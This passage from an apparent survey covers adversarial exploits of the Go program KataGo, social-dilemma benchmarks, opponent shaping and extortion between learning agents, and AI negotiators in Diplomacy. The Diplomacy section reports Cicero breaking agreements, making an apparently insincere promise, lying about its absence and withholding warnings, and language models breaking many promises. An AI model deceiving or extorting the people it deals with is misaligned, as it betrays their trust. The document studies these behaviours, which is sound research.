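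| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was a new idea, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The other attacks were all variations on the ring. People find these variations similar and about equally easy to stop, but a network trained to handle one often failed against the next.

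KataGo's developer suspected that its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, had learned a local way of judging whether a group is safe that fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this theory by training a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, to about the level of the top human players. It had the same weakness. Playing at 512 visits, it even lost 2.5 per cent of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

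That leaves self-play as a likely cause, since an agent that only plays itself may rarely create large rings or punish them. This experiment can't confirm that, because the transformer also learned by self-play. A better test would be to train an equally strong Go program in a league with exploiters and then attack it the same way.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary, which used less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, almost always lost once the defender searched 4,096 positions. Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much computing to be practical. But over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so covering every variation this way would be slow.

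### What a rating leaves open

The quantity that a rating misses is exploitability. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the amount a player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies, averaged over the players:

e(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [best payoff player i could get against the others − player i's payoff now]

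An agent's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent can win against it than against perfect play. It is zero only if the agent plays a Nash equilibrium strategy. A computer can calculate exploitability exactly for small games, but not for Go, which has around 10^172 possible positions. In Go, a trained adversary gives only a lower bound, because a better adversary might win more often.

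Recent work in other games also finds that agents can do well against ordinary opponents and still be exploitable. In the card game Legends of Code and Magic, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared agents that were closely matched head to head and found that their results against a learner trained to beat them differed by 28 points, though it used only one training run per defence. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that independently trained agents in a fighting game lost more than 90 per cent of the time to opponents trained to exploit them. League training and PSRO helped somewhat, but people could still beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks.

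Exploiters are more useful during training than as a final check. In a resource-sharing task for six agents, *Learning to Contest* (2026) compared training against a growing pool of learned exploiters with training against one fixed adversary. Exploitability was 1.20 to 1.51 with the pool, 1.90 to 2.24 with the fixed adversary, and 6 for an unprotected group.

Cooperative agents have the same weakness, but it is harder to test for because a hostile partner can ruin any joint score by sabotage. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) uses a method that avoids such self-defeating partners. The method still found a partner that reduced a policy's reward from 240 in self-play to 4.6. The policy probably relied on habits that it and its self-play partner had learned together. Drivers trained in one self-play population might fail to merge with strangers for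 the same reason.

A high rating is good evidence that an agent will beat opponents like those it has already met, as long as they haven't studied it. But it doesn't show how often the agent could lose to an opponent who can study it, and KataGo lost despite its high rating once people knew about the ring. Every attack on KataGo described here was trained against a fixed version of it. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defender while the attacker is still learning, which would force the attacker to keep adapting too.

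## Gathering and Melting Pot: learning agents with partly shared interests

When an attacker and a defender both keep learning at Go, every win for one is a loss for the other. When two agents' interests partly agree, the way they adapt to each other also affects how much they can gain in total. They may settle into a truce that benefits both, or into a feud that leaves them worse off.

The iterated prisoner's dilemma reduces this problem to two moves, but cooperating usually takes a series of actions. A driver who lets others merge has to judge speeds and gaps for several seconds, and no single turn of the wheel counts as cooperating. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind built two games with this feature for *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). In these games, which they call sequential social dilemmas, an agent has to learn how to cooperate or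 defect while it is still learning which earns more reward.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a set number of steps. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

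Each agent was a small neural network that estimated how much reward would follow each action and usually took the action with the highest estimate. The two agents learned separately, and each treated the other as part of its environment. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a tagged player stayed out of the game. After 40 million steps of training, they measured how often the agents fired while both were in play.

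Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or when tagged players stayed out for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful or removals were short. When apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, removing the other gains nothing. The researchers call the removal time the cost of conflict, but a longer removal gives the agent that hits first more time alone with the apples, which explains why a higher "cost" led to more shooting.

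Wolfpack rewards joint action instead. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward. Each wolf gets more if both are there, on the idea that two can better protect the carcass from scavengers. Raising the reward for joint captures, or widening the radius, increased the average number of wolves present at a capture. The wolves learned to cooperate either by meeting first and hunting together, or by one finding the prey and waiting for the other before touching it.

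### Turning behavior into a payoff table

To check whether such a game contains a social dilemma, the researchers convert it into a table like that of the prisoner's dilemma:

1. They train agents under conditions that produce peaceful behavior and others that produce aggressive behavior. Agents below one threshold of aggression count as cooperators, and agents above a second, higher threshold count as defectors.
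2. They draw agents from both groups and have them play each other in every combination.
3. They average the total rewards until the figures settle, which gives four payoffs. R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector.
4. They check that R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and that at least one motive for defecting exists. The motive is greed if T > R and fear if P > S.

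Three standard games pass this test for different reasons:

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

This definition of a social dilemma is broader than the one used so far, because in Chicken and the Stag Hunt the best move depends on what the other player does.

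Most versions of Gathering that passed the test were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed comes from the chance to take all the apples. Fear arises because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents typically take turns removing each other, so each gets some. Wolfpack produced all three kinds of dilemma, depending on the settings.

The table compares only two kinds of policy. A third kind, such as firing only after an attack, might do better than either, and the test would not show this.

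### Patient agents and larger networks

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, caring about the future makes cooperation possible, but in both Gathering and Wolfpack, agents that gave later rewards more weight defected more. In Gathering, this is probably because an attack takes effort now and brings rewards later, when the other player is gone. The agents also chose each action from what they could see at that moment, so they could not remember an attack and retaliate later. Without the threat of retaliation, giving later rewards more weight only makes attacking more attractive.

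Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behavior is to learn. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone, so the larger network made the harder behavior more common in each game. The payoff table can't predict this difference, because both games can reduce to a prisoner's dilemma. The experiment compared only two network sizes, but it gives a reason to doubt that more capable learners will be either more or less cooperative in general.

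### Testing agents with strangers

Agents that learn together can come to depend on each other's habits. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. Its cars will also have to deal with human drivers and competitors' cars.

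Melting Pot is a set of tests for this problem. Each test combines an environment (a map with its objects and rules) with a background population of bots the researchers trained beforehand. The agents under test, called focal agents, can practice in the environment as much as their designers like, but they don't meet the bots until the test starts, and they can't learn any further after that. The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone.

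In some tests, the focal agents are the majority and a few unfamiliar agents join them, which shows whether the focal agents keep cooperating. In others, the focal agents are the minority and have to adapt to behavior they have never seen. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of one agent to find out what would happen if everyone behaved as it does. In a game about running chemical reactions, some agents did well in the other tests but badly among copies of themselves, because they had specialized and relied on others to do the rest.

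Adding tests takes little work, because a new group of bots turns an existing environment into a new problem. The designers train a bot to carry out simple behaviors, then link those behaviors with a short script, such as "clean only if others are cleaning". The first version had more than 80 tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set to more than 250 tests in over 50 environments.

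### Clean Up

Clean Up, one of these environments, has seven players, an orchard and a river. Players score 1 point for each apple they eat. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and stop growing once pollution passes a certain level. Players can clean the river only from close by, so a player that cleans has to leave the orchard while the others go on eating. Players can also fire a beam that removes whoever it hits for 50 steps, which they could use as a punishment.

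Each player would like someone else to do the cleaning, and if nobody does it, there are soon no apples. How much cleaning an agent should do depends on its company, as five of the nine tests show:

| Bots in the test | What the focal agents should do |
|---|---|
| Four altruists that clean and don't mind free riders | Eat and leave the cleaning to the bots |
| Three free riders that never clean | Do all the cleaning, preferably together, so that apples grow faster than the free riders can eat them |
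| Four bots that alternate between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 of eating | Have some agents clean while the bots eat |
| One bot that cleans only when at least two others do | Have two agents start cleaning |
| One bot that cleans for the first 200 steps and then only if others do | Do some cleaning, so that the bot continues |

An agent that always cleans wastes its time in the first test, and one that never cleans gets almost nothing in the second. An agent must work out what the others are doing and adjust to it to score well across the whole set.

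### What the Melting Pot results show

Agapiou and colleagues trained several standard learning methods for a billion steps in each environment. They also trained "prosocial" versions, in which the players shared their rewards. Prosocial agents did worse overall, but in Clean Up they were the only ones that significantly outperformed a random agent.

To estimate the best possible score, the researchers trained a self-interested agent directly on each test. Even with this unfair advantage, the agent did no better than chance in the Clean Up test with three free riders.

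The prosocial agents' success doesn't show that agents with separate interests can solve the problem, because sharing rewards removes the dilemma during training. It can also leave agents unprepared for defectors. In the 2021 tests, some prosocial agents matched self-interested ones in Stag Hunt training but did much worse with strangers, because they had practiced only with cooperators and defectors exploited them. In the 2022 edition, however, prosocial agents did best at the Stag Hunt, so this weakness may depend on the learning method or the bots.

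The scores can mislead because researchers rescale them so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. In Coins, a game in which taking coins of the other player's color hurts that player, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent appeared to do well. But when Agapiou and colleagues watched the games, they found that none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking test, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of the skilled bots.

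A public contest later used Melting Pot to compare submitted agents. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), a score above 1 meant that an entry did better than the best baseline, and a score below 0 meant that it did worse than the worst baseline. The score measures how well the submitted agents did for themselves, which isn't always the same as how well they cooperated. In Clean Up, for example, an entry placed with altruists could score well without ever cleaning. *Beyond the high score* therefore also estimates a profile of each entry's cooperative abilities from the scores and what each test demands.

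### Why independent learners end up defecting

The iterated prisoner's dilemma is simple enough to show why separate learners fail. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does.

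Suppose agent 2 reacts only to agent 1's last move. It cooperates with probability p if agent 1 cooperated and with probability q if agent 1 defected. By cooperating, agent 1 loses 1 point now and raises the chance of cooperation in the next round by p − q. Cooperation from agent 2 is worth 2 points, and agent 1 discounts the next round by γ, so cooperating pays only if

2γ(p − q) > 1

The experiments used γ = 0.96, so p − q has to exceed about 0.52. Tit for Tat meets this condition easily, since its p is 1 and its q is 0. But learning agents start out behaving roughly at random. If p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, only about 11 per cent of opponents respond strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Both agents therefore usually learn to defect.

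Each agent could escape mutual defection by becoming more responsive to the other, because that would give the other a reason to cooperate. An ordinary learner doesn't account for this, since it adjusts its policy as if the other agent's policy will stay the same. In 50 runs, pairs of these "naive" learners ended with an average of −1.98 points per round, close to the −2 of permanent defection.

### Learning that takes the other's learning into account

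Opponent shaping means acting so as to influence what the other agents will learn to do. Foerster and colleagues introduced it with a learning rule called LOLA. A naive agent 1 tries to raise V¹(θ¹, θ²), its expected total reward given its own parameters θ¹ and agent 2's parameters θ². A LOLA agent tries to raise V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), the reward it expects after agent 2 has taken one more learning step, Δθ². For small steps, this leads to the update

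θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

The symbols ∇₁ and ∇₂ stand for the effect of small changes in agent 1's and agent 2's parameters. The parts of the update work as follows:

- **δ ∇₁V¹** is the naive learning step. It moves agent 1's parameters in the direction that raises its own reward, and δ sets the size of the step.
- **∇₂V¹** measures how agent 1's reward would change if agent 2 changed its policy.
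- **∇₁∇₂V²** measures how a change in agent 1's policy would alter the direction in which agent 2 learns.
- **η** is the size of the learning step that agent 1 expects agent 2 to take.

The last three parts together push agent 1 toward policies that lead agent 2 to learn behavior that benefits agent 1. In the example above, agent 1 benefits when agent 2 cooperates more, and agent 2 has more reason to cooperate if agent 1 is more responsive. The extra term therefore makes agent 1 more responsive, which moves it toward Tit for Tat, even when the naive step would move it toward defection.

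Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 points per round, and their play matched Tit for Tat 81 per cent of the time. When they estimated the terms of the update from sampled games instead of calculating them exactly, they averaged −1.17 points and matched Tit for Tat 66 per cent of the time. Foerster and colleagues also paired the two kinds of learner. The table gives the average reward per round of the agent named on the left.

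| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA does better in both columns, so an agent that cares only about its own reward has reason to switch to LOLA whichever method the other agent uses. Foerster and colleagues also tried a more elaborate learner that expects its opponent to be using LOLA. It gained nothing, scoring −1.17 to the LOLA agent's −1.14. They caution that an opponent using a broader search, instead of small learning steps, might still find a way to exploit LOLA.

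The method also worked in the Coin Game, which has the same payoffs as Melting Pot's Coins. A red agent and a blue agent each get 1 point for any coin they take, and lose 2 points when the other agent takes a coin of their color. If both take every coin they can, each averages zero. Naive learners took coins regardless of color, while about 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own color. That figure fell to about 60 per cent when the LOLA agents had to infer each other's policies from behavior instead of having access to each other's parameters. They also played only with the partners they had trained with, so the result doesn't show that they would cooperate with the unfamiliar agents in Melting Pot.

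### A simpler formula for reciprocity

LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behavior as "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. COLA tries to remove this inconsistency. *LOQA* (2024) explains that another successor, SOS, combines LOLA with a more stable learning rule.

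Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, offer a simpler approach and prove that existing shaping methods already use it implicitly. It relies on advantages, which measure how much better or worse an action turns out for an agent than its usual behavior in that situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for any number of agents. With two, agent 1 learns from this adjusted advantage in place of its own:

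A* = A¹(now) + βγ × (discounted sum of A¹ over earlier steps) × A²(now)

The number β sets the strength of the shaping. If the interaction has gone well for agent 1 so far, the sum is positive and actions that help agent 2 become more attractive. If it has gone badly, the sum is negative and those actions become less attractive.

Suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and agent 1 is considering a favor with an advantage of −1 for itself and +2 for agent 2. If the only earlier step had an advantage of +1 for agent 1, the discounted sum is 0.9 and the favor's adjusted value is −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.62, so agent 1 learns to do such favors more often. If the earlier step had an advantage of −1, the adjusted value is −2.62, so agent 1 learns to avoid such favors. The rule is a graded form of reciprocity, and it works without labels for which actions are cooperation or defection.

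### Shaping as extortion

Influencing what another agent learns is also useful for selfish purposes. When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, both did better than under mutual defection, but the LOLA agent scored higher, with −1.28 to its partner's −1.54. Press and Dyson's extortion strategies likewise benefit from an opponent that adapts, as a naive learner does.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, studied when shaping leads to cooperation instead. By their account, the best policy against a naive learner is extortion, but when two agents that have learned to extort meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both do. Such agents have to train against a mix of naive learners and other shapers. Training against naive learners teaches them to extort rather than always defect, and training against other shapers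 then turns the extortion into cooperation.

By contrast, two of Press and Dyson's extortioners lower each other's payoffs because their strategies are fixed. Agents that are still learning can change their policies in response to the pressure.

Meulemans and colleagues also derived a new training method for shapers that doesn't need access to the other agents' parameters or learning rules. A shaper plays a series of games while its naive partners learn between them, and it remembers the whole series, so it can see how they change. The main difficulty is that learners usually update from many games at once. If a naive agent learns from a batch of 100 games, one move in one game accounts for only about a hundredth of its update, but the updated policy then plays all 100 games of the next batch, so the total effect isn't small. The new method counts the effect on all the later games, which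 earlier methods underweighted. It produced cooperation in standard social dilemmas and in a harder one adapted from Melting Pot.

### Cooperation without a separate shaper

In February 2026, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, by Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google, reported that separate naive learners and shapers may be unnecessary. The group trained small neural networks with memory to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 2 points and the other lost 1.

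Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs whose move probabilities were set at random and depended only on the previous round. Nobody told the agent which kind of opponent it faced. To do well, it had to work this out and adjust its play during the game, while its parameters stayed fixed. This is called in-context learning. Agents trained this way ended up cooperating with each other under two different training methods.

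To study this process in stages, the researchers first trained an agent only against the random programs, and it learned to find the best response to each one within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by playing so that the frozen agent's best response was to cooperate on unfair terms. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative, as Meulemans and colleagues' account predicts. The same agent can thus be a naive learner within a game, where it adapts quickly, and a shaper over the course of training, as its parameters slowly change.

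Two control experiments support this explanation. Agents that trained only with other learning agents ended in mutual defection, and so did agents that trained with the full mixture but were told at the start of each game who their opponent was. The second control is more informative because those agents met the same programs, including some that reward cooperation, so variety alone can't explain the cooperation. They had no reason to adapt during the game, and extortion works only on agents that adapt.

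The extortioner's average score depended on the training method. With one method, it averaged about 0.9 points a round, less than the 1 point it would have earned from steady cooperation. With the other, it averaged about 1.25, so it earned more by exploiting the frozen agent than it would have by cooperating with an equal. The second method was also less stable in the final stage. The pairs of extortioners first moved toward cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random numbers in the run.

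Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models could come to cooperate in the same way, because they already train on varied material and adapt to what they read. But the experiments used small networks and a game with two players and two moves. A language model would also start with habits from its training text rather than the random behavior these agents started with.

### Language-model agents in Concordia

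The first Melting Pot gave its agents no way to talk, so they could signal their intentions only through actions, such as walking to the river. In Concordia, a simulation environment, language-model agents talk and describe their actions in ordinary language, so they can also ask for help, make promises or threaten to withdraw.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) uses Concordia to test how well language-model agents cope with mixed-motive situations that are new to them, as Melting Pot does for other learning agents. Several of Melting Pot's creators co-wrote the paper, which grew out of a public contest.

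An unfamiliar partner is harder to find for a language model than for an agent trained from scratch. Two models from different companies were trained on much of the same text and may share conventions about fairness and politeness. Success with a new partner is therefore weaker evidence that a model can work out what that partner is like. Pairing the model with bots whose habits are rare in human writing would be a stricter test.

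Given the extortion results, researchers could also pair a model that readily adjusts to its partner with a negotiator that cooperates only on lopsided terms, and vary how lopsided those terms are. The model's adaptability may make it both easy to cooperate with and easy to exploit. An agent that accepts any deal better than no deal is open to extortion, but one that rejects every unequal offer will lose some deals that would have benefited both sides.

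## Diplomacy: alliances, promises and betrayal

An agent that can negotiate can also break its agreements. This problem is central to the board game Diplomacy, where players need each other's help to advance but no rule makes them give it.

Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. They move armies and fleets around a map and try to capture its 34 supply centers, and a player wins by holding 18 of them. On each turn the players first negotiate, mostly in private pairs. Then they all give orders at the same time, one for each unit.

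All units are equally strong, so a lone attacker can't push out a defender, and two lone units that try to enter the same empty region block each other. A unit can support another unit's move instead of moving itself, and two units beat one. The support can come from another player's unit. Each player starts with only three or four units and so needs help from others from the beginning. The number of centers is fixed, so the seven players can't all gain at once, but any two can gain at the expense of the other five.

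### One exchange of support

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, a Diplomacy program from Meta, and gives an example of a typical bargain. Austria asks Italy to support its move from Vienna into Bohemia, and in return Italy asks Austria to support an Italian move from Greece into Bulgaria.

Suppose that Bohemia is empty, but a neighboring German army might also try to enter it. A single Turkish unit holds Bulgaria. Austria gives the support it promised for the attack on Bulgaria. Italy's army in Tyrolia, which borders both Bohemia and Vienna, can keep its own promise by supporting Austria's move from Vienna to Bohemia, or it can enter Vienna as the Austrian army leaves.

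| Italy's army in Tyrolia | Germany stays out of Bohemia | Germany also tries to enter Bohemia |
|---|---|---|
| Supports Austria, as promised | Austria enters Bohemia, Italy takes Bulgaria | Austria enters Bohemia, Italy takes Bulgaria |
| Moves to Vienna instead | Austria enters Bohemia but loses Vienna, Italy takes Bulgaria and Vienna | Austria's army is stuck in Vienna and keeps Italy out, Italy takes Bulgaria |

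If Italy keeps its promise, it gets Bulgaria, a supply center, and Austria gets a secure position on Germany's border. If Italy breaks its promise, it still gets Bulgaria and may also get Vienna, another supply center, because the move Austria wanted help with leaves Vienna empty.

Italy therefore can't do worse on this turn by breaking the promise. Breaking it hurts Italy later, when Austria strikes back and the other players, who have seen the orders, become less willing to deal with Italy. Retaliation also sustains cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but in Diplomacy a betrayal is safest when the victim loses most of its units, because it then can't retaliate much.

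### How Cicero planned its moves

Self-play alone produces poor Diplomacy players. An agent that Meta's researchers had earlier trained this way was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but did badly in games with several people, because it hadn't learned what human allies expect.

They therefore based Cicero on records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included messages. From these, a model learned to predict what a person would do, given the position and the conversation so far. A planning method called piKL then adjusted the predictions by assuming that each player i tries to maximize

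U = u(π) − λ × D(π‖τ)

Here π is the player's policy, u(π) is its expected value given what the other players do, and τ is the policy predicted from human play. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the penalty for departing. The policy that best balances expected value against this penalty gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected value.

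For example, suppose that in one position people honor an agreement 90 per cent of the time and attack the other 10 per cent, but attacking is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 1, the method predicts an attack 11 per cent of the time, close to the human rate. The prediction rises to 23 per cent with λ = 0.1 and to 94 per cent with λ = 0.02.

Messages affected the plan because they changed τ. In one test position, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. When England accepted, Cicero predicted an 85 per cent chance that England's fleet would withdraw, and pulled back its own. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted about a 90 per cent chance of an English attack, sent its fleet to attack Edinburgh and left its armies on the coast to defend. When England agreed on condition that Cicero also move two armies away from the coast, Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept the armies in place.

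Cicero used a much smaller λ to choose its own moves (0.003) than to predict other players' moves. It would therefore choose a move that people were 100 times less likely to make than the alternative after the same conversation, as long as the move's estimated value was more than about 0.014 higher. Cicero's earlier messages thus did little to keep it from making a better move.

### From planned moves to messages

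A language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote Cicero's messages. The planner steered it with "intents", sets of moves for Cicero and for the player receiving the message. Cicero's moves in the intent were the ones it actually planned to make that turn. For the other player, Cicero chose the likely moves that would help Cicero most, and the message tended to propose them.

To train the language model, the researchers had to label millions of human messages with the moves they implied. Players' actual moves were a poor guide because some players had lied and others had changed their minds. The researchers therefore trained the model that did the labelling only on turns in which a player appeared to have told the truth.

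Expert reviewers judged 93 per cent of the resulting messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76 per cent for a language model that saw neither the intents nor the board. Several filters then checked each message before Cicero sent it:

- Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense and caught 83 per cent of it in a small test.
- Another filter looked for messages that contradicted the intent and caught 65 per cent of them.
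- A third estimated how a message would affect the other players' moves and blocked it if it lowered Cicero's expected result.

The last filter could stop Cicero from warning a player about a coming attack. Cicero could therefore hide a hostile plan without saying anything false.

Cicero made a new plan every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest one. It didn't consider how a message or a broken agreement might affect its relationships later in the game.

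Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, against 12.4 per cent for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game. The opponents didn't know they were playing a program, and none of their messages during the games suggested they had noticed.

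### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, went further and said it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues searched the game records and disputed both claims in *AI Deception* (2023). They consider a commitment honest only if the speaker means it when making it and then carries it out.

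Cicero sometimes went back on its agreements. As Austria, it attacked Russia after they had agreed not to attack each other. When the human player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it. As France, it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. Its design allowed this because Cicero could make a promise that matched its current plan, and the next message could change that plan.

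Park and colleagues also cite a case where they believe Cicero never meant what it promised. Playing France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England to help if anyone invaded there. Once England was reassured, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero had agreed to the plan against England before making the promise, so a later change of mind can't explain the betrayal.

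Cicero may still have made the promise without calculating that a lie would help. Its planner chose moves for the current turn only, and a model that imitated people supplied the moves for later turns. A promise to help if someone invades concerns later turns, so the planner had little control over it. The language model had also learned from human players, who often lie, and the filter missed about a third of the messages that contradicted Cicero's plans. This explanation is a guess about one exchange, but it fits how the system worked.

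By Park and colleagues' definition, a system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, whether or not it has intentions. A designer who wants to know what went wrong still has to distinguish a promise that was false when it was made from a later change of plan, because the two need different fixes. Better filters might stop the false promises, but to stop the broken ones, the planner would have to treat earlier promises as constraints or penalize plans that lose trust.

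One of Cicero's lies had nothing to do with strategy. After Cicero went offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. It had probably learned this kind of excuse from human players' messages.

These examples refute the claim that Cicero never betrayed an ally, but they don't show whether it was "largely" honest. That depends on how often it broke its word compared with how often people do.

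### Better at tactics than at persuasion

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tried to measure this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They ran 24 games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. The human players knew that some opponents were programs. Before each round of talks, these players entered their planned moves. They also marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages they suspected.

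Cicero won 20 of the games, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 places and would have won about 14 games if they had been only as good as the people. Supply-center counts are better evidence of its strength. Cicero finished with more centers on average than people did with each of the seven powers, including 7.9 to their 1.0 with Austria.

The researchers counted a message as persuasive if it suggested a move that the recipient had not planned but then made. People succeeded in 21.1 per cent of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9 per cent. Distrust may explain some of that gap, since the players were watching for programs and became good at spotting them.

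Communication also gave Cicero little advantage in 180 games against itself. Some copies could communicate and others couldn't, and the most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centers, compared with 2.8 for playing France instead of Russia.

A program looked for broken commitments by translating messages into moves and comparing them with the orders that followed. It flagged 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5 per cent of people's messages to each other and 1.2 per cent of their messages to Cicero. Cicero appears to have been somewhat more reliable than its opponents, which supports Meta's milder claim. But the comparison is rough, because only about half of the flagged messages were actually broken commitments and the program couldn't detect the betrayal of a general alliance.

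People nevertheless marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as suspected lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. They also lied to Cicero more often. By the paper's counts, they marked about 5.3 per cent of their own messages to Cicero as lies, compared with about 2.0 per cent of those to people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players thought Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge. If so, a negotiator that never punishes betrayal encourages others to betray it, even if it is honest itself.

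*Should I Trust You?* (2025) flags proposals that are likely to be deceptive, using the model that estimated the value of Cicero's positions.

### General language models at the table

Cicero needed a purpose-built planner and training on years of human games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues let ordinary language models play without special training. Their software describes the board in text, lists legal moves and nearby enemies for each unit, and keeps a private diary for each model. The models send messages, rate every other power on a scale from enemy to ally, and then give orders.

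In the main comparison, each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The score combined years survived, supply centers held and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 second with 40.6, a difference well within the margin of error. Larger models generally did better, but even strong models gave many orders that the rules didn't allow.

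When players could not negotiate, o3 beat Kimi-K2, the other leading model, by 3.1 points, compared with 0.65 when they could. In the games with negotiation, o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbors even as its army grew. Duffy and colleagues suggest that these good relations made it less likely to take its allies' territory.

They then measured how often four models kept their promises in eight games per model. One copy of GPT-4o picked out promises from the messages, and a second compared those promises with the next set of orders. The table shows the share of each kind of promise that the models broke.

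| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support a unit or position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Overall, Gemini-2.5-Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35.2 per cent, and Kimi-K2 the largest, 51.2 per cent. Part of the gap arose because they made different kinds of promises. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's were offers to attack together, which every model usually broke. With Kimi-K2's mix of promises, Gemini-2.5-Flash would have broken about 40 per cent.

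These figures can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76 per cent, which is a share of all messages, most of which contained no promise. They also include mistakes, because the second judge treated a failure to act as a broken promise, even if the model had forgotten to give support or written the order incorrectly.

Duffy and colleagues interpret the table as evidence of strategy, with models keeping promises that require little sacrifice and breaking those that limit their freedom. Incompetence could produce much the same pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and many of the models left their units in place more than half the time. To keep a promise of support, a model has to write a valid order that matches its ally's. The standard instructions listed possible supports for a model's own units, but the model had to work out supports for other players' units itself.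 Incompetence doesn't explain why Kimi-K2 broke promises not to attack more than twice as often as Gemini did, so the column for those promises is the best evidence of a real difference in reliability.

The check on the judges was weak too. Three copies of GPT-4o with different settings agreed only moderately on a sample of 50 messages, and agreement among copies of one model doesn't show that their judgments are correct.

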